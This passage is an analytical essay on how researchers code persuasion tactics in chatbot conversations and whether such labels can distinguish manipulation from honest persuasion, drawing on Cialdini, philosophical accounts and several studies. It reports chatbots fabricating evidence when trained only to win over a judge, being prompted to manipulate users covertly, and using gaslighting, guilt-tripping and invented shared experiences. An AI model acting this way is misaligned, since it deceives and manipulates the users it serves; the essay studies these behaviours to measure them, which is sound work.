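The majority rule is good at removing false alarms. If each judge wrongly marks a cue in 10% of the answers that lack it, almost none of those errors survive. But the rule also exaggerates the difference between obvious and subtle cues. If the two kinds occur equally often, a single judge would report them in a ratio of 7 to 3, while the majority rule would give almost 8 to 1. Judges who have trained together tend to notice the same things, so the real distortion is probably smaller. Reciprocity, at 1.9%, may be rare in those answers partly because it is hard to spot, and the judges' separate labels would show how much this lowers the figure.

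A code that nobody uses can receive a perfect agreement score. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), neither human coder found a single case of a tactic called negative fabrication. Observed and chance agreement are then both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The paper reports a different coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, as 1.00 because the coders agreed on every item. This agreement is not evidence that they would recognise the tactic if they saw it.

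A chatbot study could have the same problem with unity or reciprocity. One remedy is to write messages that contain the cue and add them to the sample that both coders label. Another is to publish the four counts for each code, as in the scarcity table above, so readers can see how many positive cases the agreement is based on.

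## Can a principle's label separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

Even if two coders agree on every label, they can't tell from the labels whether a chatbot treated people fairly. A principle of influence explains why someone says yes, but whether it was wrong to persuade them that way seems to depend on other facts.

The gym's chatbot might tell a user, "Dr Amin says to rest that knee for two weeks and then start with the beginners' class." Dr Amin could be a physiotherapist who gives exactly this advice for this kind of injury, or the gym could have made her up. The wording is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the wording has to give both the same code, authority. A sharper definition or a better coder wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show whether Dr Amin and her advice are real.

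Other facts can vary in the same way. Dr Amin may be real but have a doctorate in history, so her opinion about knees is irrelevant. She may be a good physiotherapist who earns a commission on every class, which the chatbot doesn't mention. Or the advice may help fill an empty class without helping the knee. Each of these facts bears on whether the chatbot manipulated the user, but the code is authority in every case.

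So the label can't show whether a single message is manipulative. It could still be a warning sign if manipulative messages carry it more often than honest ones do.

### Cialdini's own line

In the epilogue of *Influence*, Cialdini separates legitimate persuasion from manipulation by whether the evidence is truthful. He writes that professionals who "play fairly by the rules of shortcut response" are allies of the people they persuade, while those who "falsify, counterfeit, or misrepresent the evidence" that triggers the shortcuts are enemies. He gives the example of two toothpaste advertisers who both use social proof. One accurately reports that a brand is the best seller, which is useful evidence for shoppers who need toothpaste, while the other fakes that kind of evidence by hiring actors to praise the brand in staged street interviews.

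Cialdini objects to fake cues because each one makes the shortcut less reliable, so people use it less and cope worse with a busy day. He doesn't object to the profit motive, which everyone has to some extent. On this view, a false cue harms even people who never saw it, much as forged banknotes harm people who never handle one. Cialdini recommends retaliation. For example, someone who finds that a nightclub kept people queuing outside a half-empty room should leave and tell the rest of the queue why.

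Cialdini has kept to this position. Anders (2015) interviewed him for *New Technologies Persuade in Old Ways*, where he said that people generally do well by following social proof or an authority, but that this makes them vulnerable to "people who counterfeit the evidence". In *What Most Marketers Get Wrong About Influence* (2026), an interview with the marketing agency 97th Floor, he says that persuaders are ethical when they point to a principle that is "truly present in the situation": "You've just educated them into assent." He also wants advice from AI systems to include an ethical component, so that both sides gain. According to the interview, managers trained in the principles got better results when the principle was already true of the situation. The interview gives no figures for this, and Cialdini's institute sells courses in honest influence, so the claim needs better support.

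The nightclub is a harder case than the toothpaste because the queue is real. Cialdini counts it as false evidence because passers-by wrongly infer that the club is full. The test therefore has to apply to what people infer from a cue as well as to the cue itself. This matters particularly for scarcity, because a seller can make a deadline true by choosing to enforce it. If the gym's chatbot says that the joining fee goes up at midnight, and the gym then raises it, the deadline was real. A visitor may correctly infer that waiting will cost him money, but he may also infer that the current price is unusually good, which is false if the gym runs the same offer every month.

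Cialdini isn't quite consistent about whether marketers should create scarcity. When Anders asked how scarcity could work online, where supply seems infinite, Cialdini said people could create it with a short-lived offer, and he praised Groupon for doing so expertly. In the 2026 interview he advises marketers to point to real limits and not manufacture them, but a Groupon deadline is both real and manufactured.

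A true cue can also lead to a bad deal. In a note to *Influence*, Cialdini describes pest-control firms that inspect homes for free. Most householders who accept the inspection and are convinced they need treatment hire the same firm, apparently out of obligation. Since these customers rarely compare prices, some firms charge them more than competitors would. He calls those firms unscrupulous, although the inspection really was free and nobody faked anything. That judgment depends on his other condition, that both sides gain, and a coder can't tell from the free inspection whether the customer gained.

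His advice to speak 20 to 25% faster than normal can conflict with the truth condition. He recommends it because listeners then assume the speaker has no doubts, so a speaker who does have doubts would be giving them a false cue.

### The argument that the label is itself a warning

Some definitions of manipulation come close to describing Cialdini's principles. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, with manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. Cialdini's principles are heuristics, so under this definition a coder who finds a principle at work has found manipulation, whether or not the cue is true.

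Someone who agrees because of a cue hasn't weighed the offer. If the cue is a claim of expertise and the expert turns out to be real, that is partly luck, since a convincing fake would have got the same answer. The nurses who were ready to give a double dose on an unknown caller's word would presumably have done the same for a real doctor, so their readiness didn't distinguish the two. An honest persuader who relies on the cue therefore gets agreement that doesn't depend on whether agreeing is a good idea. A chatbot has less excuse for this than a busy salesperson, because it can explain the reasons at any length the user likes. A true cue may also be the better tool for a manipulator, because nobody can expose it as a lie. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) make a related point in *Online Manipulation*, writing that "the truth can also be used to control our decision-making". For example,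 a manipulator can tell a woman what her friends believe in the hope that she will believe it too.

Relying on experts, or on other people's experience, is often rational. A patient who can't read clinical trials would make a worse decision if he set aside his doctor's opinion and judged the evidence alone. His trust isn't irrational just because a fake doctor would also have fooled him. A broken thermometer would fool anyone who reads it, but reading a thermometer is still sensible as long as most of them work.

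The dispute then depends on how reliable the cues are. Cialdini says that each of his six principles gives "a highly reliable cue" about when saying yes is the better choice, while Susser and colleagues describe heuristics as unreliable shortcuts. Neither passage gives a rate for how often the cues are right, and there probably isn't a single one. When a stranger phones and claims to be from the bank's fraud department, the claim is often false, whereas a chatbot's suggestion that someone who is changing religion talk to a priest makes almost no claim that could be false. Reliability also depends on who picks the cue. A shopper who looks up what other parents bought gets a fairer sample than one who hears only the figures that the shop chose to mention.

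El-Sayed and colleagues allow for this reply. In a footnote they cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that in uncertain situations simple rules based on experience can lead to better decisions than complex analysis. Their full definition of manipulation also requires that the influence be likely to subvert or degrade the person's cognitive autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making. Citing a real and relevant expert need not do that, and could count as trustworthy evidence. The shorter wording in their abstract omits this condition, so a coder using the abstract would label far more messages as manipulation than one using the full definition.

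A code for authority also doesn't show that the user took a mental shortcut. They may have treated Dr Amin's opinion as one consideration among several and thought about it for a week.

A principle's label can still be a sign that manipulation is more likely, but the strength of that sign depends on how often honest messages carry the same cue. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests from a chatbot are manipulative, and that 6 of those 10 cite an authority. If 36 of the 90 honest requests also cite one, then 6 of the 42 requests with the authority code are manipulative, or 14%, which is only slightly above the original 10%. Now suppose that 6 of the manipulative requests set a deadline but only 9 of the honest ones do. Then 6 of the 15 requests with a deadline are manipulative, or 40%, which is a good reason to look at them. These numbers are invented. To get real ones, a researcher would first have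 to judge whether each message in a sample is manipulative without relying on its label.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on what those other grounds should be. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Susser and colleagues have an influential theory of the first kind, and Noggle has one of the second. A coder would record different things under each theory.

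Susser and colleagues define manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions, one that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, and the decision remains their own, but hidden influence prevents this.

An influencer doesn't have to explain the psychology to avoid being manipulative. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to frighten them, so its influence isn't hidden. The same picture would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to print it so that people would drink instead of smoke.

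Susser and colleagues also list exploiting weaknesses in how people decide and targeting the individual as marks of manipulative practices, though strictly only hiddenness is necessary. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) combines hiddenness, exploitation and targeting in a short definition of online manipulation, so a coder would have to choose between a strict test and a looser one.

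A coder following this account would record whether the user could tell what the chatbot was for, whether the message exploited a weakness, and whether the chatbot had tailored it to this particular user. On the gym's own website, the purpose is fairly obvious. If a general assistant recommends the gym because the gym paid for the recommendation, and doesn't mention the payment, the purpose is hidden, though the wording may be identical. The coder would not need to show that the user gave in, because Susser and colleagues separate manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to succeed.

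A well-known difficulty is that some manipulation is quite open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples, which are hard not to notice. Susser and colleagues accept that open influence of this kind isn't manipulation. In their example, a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink has friends who parade martinis in front of him. If he can't resist, they have coerced him, and if he can but drinks anyway, he has acted on a bad reason. Either way, they haven't manipulated him. This view is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

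**Faulty mental states.** In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. Ideally, a belief is true and an emotion fits the situation. Attention falls short of its ideal when someone dwells on what matters less to the choice, so on this view a true cue can be used to manipulate. A gym's midnight deadline may be real and still take up so much of a visitor's attention that he never considers whether he would go.

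The coder would have to write down what the message invites the user to believe, feel or attend to, and check whether the facts justify it. The result depends very much on whose standards the coder applies. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centered because it defines manipulation by what the influencer intends to do to the other person's attitudes. On Noggle's 1996 version, someone who sincerely believes his own bad argument doesn't manipulate anyone by offering it. Other philosophers with influencer-centered accounts prefer an objective test, which requires the mental state to be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. The objective test is the practical one for a chatbot, since coders can't use a codebook to determine what a language model intends.

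This account has trouble with pressure, because nagging and emotional blackmail need not mislead anyone. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to cover them by arguing that pressure works when people act against their better judgement, and that doing so is also a mistake. In his encyclopedia entry, he leaves open whether this argument will convince people.

Susser and colleagues object from the other side with a case in which someone is manipulated into a better decision. Your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree is a bad idea, and that you worry about your weight. They quietly post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that your friends manipulated you, even though every belief you formed was true.

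El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Rational persuasion can end badly. For example, good arguments might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. Manipulation is, on many accounts, harmful in itself because it damages the person's ability to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may be healthy for one user and dangerous for another who is already underweight.

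Coders have transcripts but rarely know what happened to the user afterwards, so they would record how the message tries to persuade: with relevant facts, by misrepresenting something, or by exploiting a heuristic in a way that is likely to damage the decision. El-Sayed and colleagues also list features of AI models that contribute to persuasion, and several match Cialdini's principles. Flattery and claims of shared interests come under building trust and rapport, which they regard as a basis for both rational persuasion and manipulation. "Social conformity pressure" comes under manipulative strategies. Authority appears as "fake expertise/false authority", under deception. A coder would check whether the expertise is real before applying that label, so the label already includes a judgement about legitimacy.

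They admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body. A single label for the whole conversation would leave out either the evidence or the shaming.

Susser also worked on this paper, but its definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden. That changes some verdicts, as these cases show:

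| Case | Principle code | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | El-Sayed and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gym's chatbot cites an invented doctor | Authority | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Friends quietly post accurate articles about alcohol and weight | None | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Probably rational persuasion |
| A friend openly makes you feel guiltier than you should, until you agree | None | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Probably manipulative |
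| A state tells residents, accurately, that 90% of them pay their taxes | Social proof | Possibly manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Depends on whether the figure degrades the decision |

Minnesota actually used the tax message to get the other 10% to pay. Susser and colleagues call it "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed it, because the state may have hidden its purpose. The invented doctor is manipulative under all three accounts. Their classifications differ when the facts are accurate, so a researcher who reports a rate of manipulation has to say which account they used.

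The labels can also miss objectionable conduct. In two of the table's four cases, the conduct is wrong under at least one account, but none of the seven codes would apply.

A genuine authority can also use pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential book on informed consent. A doctor recommends a drug that the patient needs and makes it clear that she would be upset if the patient refused. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, even though the doctor is qualified and right. Cialdini makes a distinction that fits this case, between someone who is *an* authority, who is credible because of expertise and trustworthiness, and someone *in* authority, who can reward or punish. Most codebooks put both under one label.

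Knowing whose interest the influence serves isn't enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Cialdini doesn't object to persuaders who profit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who accept that a well-meant nudge helps still ask whether it is manipulative. A coder who records only that the user benefited would therefore miss part of what people object to.

According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on what manipulation is matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. A study of chatbots could therefore avoid these disagreements by recording truth, relevance, openness and pressure separately, and readers could then apply whichever account of manipulation they accept.

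### What a true cue is worth

A cue's relevance is hard to record without some idea of what the cue could be relevant to, and this varies a great deal between principles. Some true cues are evidence that the chatbot's claim is correct, while others give a reason to do something without supporting any claim.

| Principle | What a true cue can give the user | What it can't show | How much the label can do |
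|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Evidence for the claim, if the expert knows the subject and is free to say otherwise | Anything outside the expert's field | Very little; it points to a fact to check |
| Social proof | Evidence that the choice works for people, if they resemble the user and chose freely | That it will work for this user | Very little; it points to a fact to check |
| Scarcity | A reason to decide soon, for someone who already wants the thing | That the thing is any good | Some; it marks pressure on time |
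| Liking | Pleasant company | That the claim is true or the offer good | More than for the others, but no verdict |
| Commitment and consistency | A reason to keep a promise, or a reminder of the user's own goal | That the user should still want what he wanted then | Some; the coder has to ask what he committed to |
| Reciprocity | A reason for thanks, or for a favour of similar size | That the purchase is worth its price | Some; the coder has to compare the gift with the request |
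| Unity | A reason to help the group, if the request really helps it | That the advice is right | Some; more if the speaker is a chatbot |

Counts of appeals to authority and social proof are the least useful for identifying manipulation, because honest advisers use both all the time. Even checking whether the claims are true can miss a misleading message. Suppose a chatbot says in June that nine in ten new members pick the annual plan, using an accurate figure from January, when the plan was half price. That figure is poor evidence for someone who would pay full price.

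Scarcity has a narrower proper use than the other principles. In the cookie experiment the shortage was real, and tasters valued the cookies most when they had seen the supply drop from ten to two because other tasters wanted some. Cialdini comments that "the scarce cookies didn't taste any better". He advises people who feel the pull of scarcity to ask whether they want to own the thing or use it. Scarcity may matter to a collector, but someone who wants to eat, drive or exercise gets the same use from a common thing as from a rare one. A true "two places left on Tuesday" therefore helps a visitor who has already decided to come, but distracts one who hasn't.

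Of Cialdini's labels, liking comes closest to separating reasons from other influences, since praising a visitor's good questions gives him no reason to join. But a non-rational influence can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a date or a job interview. The clothes show very little about what someone is like from day to day, but few people would call wearing them manipulation. A chatbot's friendly tone may well be harmless in the same way.

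Deliberate charm can be worse than accidental charm, even though a chatbot has to write in some tone. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges, that some influence is unavoidable, with the example of a man on a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into one another. He uses this to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The shove is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable.

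Coders can identify false claims of shared experience more easily when the speaker is a chatbot. A person who says "I love running in the rain too" may be telling the truth, and may then have useful opinions on shoes. A chatbot has never run in the rain, so the coder can mark the cue as false just from knowing who is speaking. El-Sayed and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems can't have emotions or bonds, so a chatbot that seeks rapport always risks deceiving the user. But a compliment on a user's steady training may be accurate, so the coder can't mark it as false just because it came from a chatbot.

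The label "commitment" doesn't specify what the user was committed to or who chose it. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber showed to drivers who were about to stop work, such as one telling a driver he was $10 away from making $330. The sum may have been right, but the app had chosen $330 arbitrarily, so the message gave the driver no reason of his own to continue. If he had set out that morning to earn $330 for rent, the same message would have been a helpful reminder. A promise that other people rely on is a stronger reason to follow through, since breaking it may wrong them, but few users make such promises to a chatbot.

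Reciprocity can also involve a real obligation, which makes a true cue easy to abuse. In the 2026 interview, Cialdini describes a study at McDonald's restaurants in Colombia and Brazil, where families whose children got a balloon on the way in spent 25% more on food than families who got it on the way out. The balloon was a real gift, but a thank-you would have settled any debt it created, and it didn't increase anyone's need for food. A coder can at least compare the size of the gift with the size of the request, which takes judgement but no outside information.

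An appeal to unity gives someone a reason to agree only when the group has something at stake. If a nurse asks another nurse to support a campaign for safer staffing, their shared profession is a good part of the argument. If a gym's chatbot invites a nurse to "train with your own", the appeal to her profession gives her no information about the classes, and the chatbot isn't a nurse. The request might still be fair if nurses founded the gym and she would enjoy their company, but the coder would have to find that out from the gym.

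## What do coders do when a chatbot invokes a principle honestly?

When a chatbot cites a real expert or a real deadline, researchers have four ways of handling it. Some label the cue without judging whether it is true, and some include a condition about truth in the label's definition. Others decide in advance which strategies are acceptable, or ask raters to judge manipulation separately.

### Labelling the cue, true or false

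Israelsen and colleagues took the simplest approach in their study of advice on religion. In one case, a simulated user who had been Jewish all their life felt drawn to becoming a Jehovah's Witness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that former members "consistently report high psychological costs of leaving", that the group has a well-documented history of failed prophecies, and that it has "serious documented problems". Six people rated the answer 1.2 on average, where 1 means it strongly discourages the change. The coder labelled the highlighted passages consistency, social proof and authority.

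The labels are defensible, since former members are other people and the study counts references to documented historical evidence as authority. But the claims need different checks. A coder could compare the group's dated predictions with what happened. Finding out what former members "consistently" report would take a survey, because the ones who write about leaving may not be typical. Whether the problems are "serious" is partly a matter of judgement. The coder recorded none of this, so an accurate warning and an invented slur would get the same three labels.

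When a Protestant who felt drawn to the same group asked a similar question, GPT 5.4 answered differently. It listed concerns such as shunning, but it also advised the user to read the group's materials, Christian critiques, neutral academic overviews and the testimony of former members, "both fair and hostile". This would presumably count as authority too, but following the advice lets the user check whether the model was right, whereas a user told only that problems are "documented" has to trust the model.

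Coders can reasonably ignore whether a chatbot's claims are true if the researcher only wants to know which shortcuts its wording could trigger, and doing so lets them code from the text alone. The count becomes a problem when readers take it as evidence of bad conduct. Israelsen and colleagues slightly encourage this reading by using Cialdini's older phrase, "weapons of influence", and reporting light to moderate evidence of such weapons in all 28 answers.

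### Putting honesty into the definition

Wei and colleagues define social proof as highlighting what the majority does or believes, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial". The quoted clause may be a condition, so that a coder should apply the label only when the majority really does or believes this and is right to. Or it may describe the listener, who assumes that the majority must be right, which is how Cialdini explains the principle.

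The researchers' procedure fits the second reading better. The language model that labelled the arguments received the prosecutor's text and the definition of one strategy at a time. For social proof, it didn't receive the case evidence, so it couldn't check whether a claim about the majority was accurate.

Under the stricter reading, a chatbot that lies more can seem to use a principle less. Suppose an honest chatbot and a dishonest one each send 100 messages, and each claims in 50 of them that most people choose a product. All of the honest chatbot's claims are true, and 40 of the dishonest one's are false. The strict definition counts only the true claims, so the honest chatbot has a social proof rate of 50% and the dishonest one a rate of 10%.

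The stricter reading also requires coders to research the facts behind every label. Two coders who disagree about a message might have read it differently or found different facts, and an agreement figure wouldn't show which. They also couldn't code claims that nobody can check. The opposite design, a label that applies only when the expertise isn't real, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' "false authority", has the same drawback.

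### Sorting the strategies in advance

Wei and colleagues also divide their 42 strategies into 31 "aligned" ones, which they treat as acceptable, and 11 "misaligned" ones. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, social punishment and impersonating an authority.

They don't organise the list by Cialdini's principles, so matching the two takes some interpretation. The closest matches all fall on the acceptable side:

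| Principle | Closest strategies, all sorted as acceptable | Nearest unacceptable strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Favor, door-in-the-face | False promises |
| Commitment and consistency | Public commitment, foot-in-the-door | None |
| Social proof | Social proof, non-expert testimonial | Social punishment (forcing someone to conform through group pressure) |
| Authority | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement | Authority impersonation |
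| Liking | Complimenting, shared values | None |
| Scarcity | Supply scarcity, time pressure | None |
| Unity | Alliance building, loyalty appeals | Social punishment |

A fake deadline can still be marked unacceptable, because the labelling model checks for each strategy separately. It can label an invented deadline both as time pressure, which is acceptable, and as false information, which isn't. The scheme's main strength is that it, in effect, codes truth separately from tactics.

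A test that looks for false statements misses some conduct people object to. Wei and colleagues accept time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which they describe as often unconscious. If manipulation is understood as hidden influence, priming is an obvious candidate.

The researchers also used this sorting in training. Their prompts allowed a model to use any of the 31 acceptable strategies and none of the other 11. When they trained models only to change the belief of another model playing a sceptical judge, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One trained model cited surveillance video from a public house, although the trials took place between 1674 and 1913. In other runs, the researchers deducted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy from a reward based mainly on the change in the judge's belief, measured from 0 to 1. Misaligned strategies fell by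 more than half, but most of the drop was in coercive ones, and distortions were harder to remove. This rule did not penalise a true deadline, whatever its purpose.

Their check on truth relied on the numbered list of evidence that came with every trial. A model searched the prosecutor's argument for specific facts, such as a named person, an object or a date, that appeared nowhere on the list. Wei and colleagues report that a model can't reliably find fabrications if simply asked to look for them. The procedure tests whether a claim is on the list, so it would flag a true fact about an 1849 assault that the list left out and accept a witness's lie that the list included.

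People checked only part of this labelling. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on the 11 misaligned strategies in 30 trials, rather than assigning their own labels, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts (kappa 0.81). The paper gives no agreement figure for the acceptable strategies, so it offers no evidence on how reliably the model recognised social proof or expert endorsement.

### Rating manipulation separately

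Contro and colleagues treated tactics and manipulation as separate questions. Each prompt for their ChatbotManip dataset combined a scenario, its possible outcomes, the outcome the chatbot should aim for, and an instruction about how to get there. The scenarios covered shopping, personal decisions, past referendums and disputed propositions. In one, an assistant called FamilyPass helps a family prepare for airport security and tries to sell them a paid fast pass. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the conversations, including the user's side.

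Most prompts named one of seven manipulation tactics that the team took from Noggle's encyclopedia entry. The rest told the chatbot only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. Seven paid annotators, who had to pass a test on the definitions, reviewed 553 conversations. They rated the tactics in each one and also rated a general statement that the AI agent was being manipulative. A rater could therefore find a tactic without finding manipulation, or the reverse.

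| Instruction to the chatbot | Conversations that raters found manipulative |
|---|---|
| Use a named manipulation tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

The result for the "be persuasive" prompts is the most interesting because they didn't ask for any particular tactic. The general rating also distinguished helpful conversations from persuasive ones, which a count of techniques can't do when it finds one in nearly every reply.

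Raters found gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, fear enhancement in 27% and guilt-tripping in 26%. The gaslighting figure needs caution because Contro and colleagues define the tactic as causing someone to doubt their own judgement and so rely more on the manipulator's advice, and a good argument can also have that effect. The gym visitor who learns that his classes cost £96 when a pass costs £35 has reason to doubt his judgement about classes, and perhaps to listen to the chatbot next time.

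Agreement was also poor on gaslighting. Three annotators rated each of 100 conversations, and the team calculated both Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, which is designed for cases where one category is much more common than the other. If 80% of conversations are manipulative, alpha, much like kappa, subtracts about 68% as chance agreement, while AC1 subtracts only 32%. AC1 is therefore usually higher on such data.

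| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The raters agreed more about whether the chatbot was manipulative than about how it manipulated. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to rate manipulation directly, but the conversations probably made agreement easy. Most came from a model that was trying either to manipulate or to be helpful, and presumably few were borderline, such as one where a seller mentions a true deadline once.

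The study measured how manipulative a conversation looks to a reader, so the ratings also can't reveal a convincing lie. The annotators had only the conversation, many of the scenarios were fictional, and none of the seven tactics is about making a false claim. If the gym's chatbot politely cited an invented doctor, a rater would have no particular reason to mark it as manipulative.

Comparing this list with Wei and colleagues' shows that whether a tactic counts as manipulation can depend on who classifies it. Contro and colleagues include "reciprocity pressure", which is doing a small favour before a request so that the person feels obliged to agree. Wei and colleagues list a very similar strategy, "favor", as acceptable. A chatbot that sends a free training plan and then asks for a booking could easily fit both definitions. Contro and colleagues would then count it as a manipulation tactic,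 and Wei and colleagues would count it as aligned persuasion. Neither definition refers to the size of the request or the value of the gift.

### Did the user ask for it?

Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, recorded whether the user had asked for a recommendation. They had a language model write 630 conversations between a chatbot and a user, divided equally into three kinds. A conversation is "solicited" if the user explicitly asked for a recommendation, "unsolicited" if the chatbot brought up a product without being asked, and "no-sales" if the chatbot recommended nothing. Two annotators checked the labels and found ten borderline cases, all unsolicited recommendations with subtle wording.

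Whether the user asked is a context code that is easier to assign than most, because the answer is normally in the transcript. A language model can assign it fairly well. GPT-4 put 86% of the conversations in the right category when the prompt included an example of each category, and 65% when it didn't.

For 330 of the study's conversations, Deol and colleagues used eleven tactics from research on salespeople, including rational persuasion, ingratiation, exchange and pressure. They used the same eleven for solicited and unsolicited conversations, so in their data the name of the tactic does not indicate whether the user wanted a recommendation.

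A request doesn't make the recommendation impartial, though. Even in the solicited conversations, the prompt specified which branded product the chatbot should suggest. When a user who sleeps badly asks about weighted blankets, for example, the chatbot recommends the ComfortFit because its instructions require it. A codebook therefore needs separate codes for whether the user asked for a recommendation and whether it was sponsored.

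An unsolicited recommendation isn't necessarily dishonest either. The gym's message about the monthly pass gave the visitor a useful calculation that he hadn't asked for. In Deol and colleagues' data, unsolicited recommendations are hard to separate from dishonest ones, because some of the unsolicited prompts told the chatbot to manipulate and trick the user covertly, while the matching solicited prompts forbade covert manipulation. A program trained on those conversations might learn to detect covert manipulation and miss unsolicited recommendations that are made openly.

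Users also often ask for help without asking for a product. "I can't sleep" may be such a request. Deol and colleagues' labelling rule requires an explicit request, while their prompt for solicited conversations told the chatbot to attend to products the user was hinting at. A third value, "asked for help but not for a product", would cover many of these cases.

In one example of unsolicited persuasion, a user complains about a loud alarm, and the chatbot replies that a friend recently switched to a clock that imitates sunrise, then recommends a brand. The chatbot has no such friend, so the cue is false.

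### What honest use requires of a chatbot

A chatbot can use authority and social proof honestly if it cites a real expert or a real survey, preferably with enough detail for the user to find the source. But the chatbot needs access to that source, since a language model can make up a plausible survey result.

A chatbot can invent a claim and then fail to identify it as false. Wei and colleagues asked models whether claims the models had invented were true facts about the case, and the models accepted some of them. They accepted more when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately, and more after further training in persuasion. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is hallucination, not deception. In another experiment, they trained models to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.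 The practical lesson for coders is to record whether a cue is true and leave open whether the chatbot lied.

A chatbot that writes "We parents know what mornings are like" is making a false appeal to unity. If the gym has asked parents who train there, the chatbot could honestly write "Many parents who train here find mornings hard", but this appeals to other people's experience rather than a shared identity. An honest chatbot will often have to replace appeals to unity and similarity with reports about other people. The exception is a "we" that refers to an organisation. If a nurses' union runs the chatbot, "we nurses" may be a fair way for the union to address its members, provided they know a machine is writing on its behalf.

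An honest scarcity claim requires current information. A chatbot with no connection to the booking system has no basis for saying that two places are left on Tuesday. An honest appeal to commitment requires an accurate account of what the user said. Coders can check this more easily than usual, because they can often compare "You told me you'd run 10 km by October" with what the user wrote. If the chatbot draws on earlier conversations, coders need those transcripts too.

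Reciprocity is the most awkward case. A chatbot can produce a training plan in seconds for any visitor, at almost no cost to the gym. Perhaps the visitor owes thanks for it, but not a £35 membership. Most of us would thank a stranger for directions, even though she loses very little by giving them, and the plan may be worth a good deal to the visitor. The gym also paid for the chatbot. But we generally feel most indebted to people who went to some trouble, and nobody gave anything up for this visitor. The least manipulative approach is probably for the chatbot to give him the plan and add that there's no need to book.

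Concessions are also hard to code, because the coder may have to see the chatbot's instructions to know whether a concession is honest. Suppose the chatbot uses door-in-the-face, asking the user to buy an annual membership first and then a single month. If its instructions were to begin with the annual plan because people would refuse it, the chatbot has conceded nothing, and the cue is false.

### What the transcript hides

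A chatbot's operator usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. The transcript normally shows neither these instructions nor any sponsor, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot's claims are true. Each of the studies compared here supplied some of the missing information through its design:

| Study | Are the claims true? | What were the chatbot's instructions? | Did the user ask? |
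|---|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and colleagues | Not checked | None beyond the user's question | Yes, for the model's thoughts |
| Wei and colleagues | Checked against a list of evidence | Known: win a conviction | Doesn't arise in a trial |
| Contro and colleagues | Not checked, and many scenarios are fictional | Known | Not recorded |
| Deol and colleagues | Not checked, and half the products are fictional | Known | Recorded |

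Someone who collects transcripts from a company's chatbot starts with only the text of the conversations. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, want researchers who study persuasive chatbots to publish their prompts, system instructions, model versions and any rules for processing the output. This would answer many of a coder's questions about experimental chatbots, but a coder studying a commercial one usually has to ask the company.

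DebunkBot, a chatbot that Thomas Costello and colleagues built to talk people out of conspiracy theories, wrote 1.4 million words from a single published paragraph of instructions. Wardle and colleagues found that it frequently used methods from motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, such as open questions, affirmations and summaries of what the person had said. The prompt didn't mention any of these methods, and Wardle's team call it unclear why the model relied on them so consistently. So a prompt is good evidence of a chatbot's purpose, but a coder can't use it to predict which tactics will appear, or conclude from a tactic that the operator asked for it.

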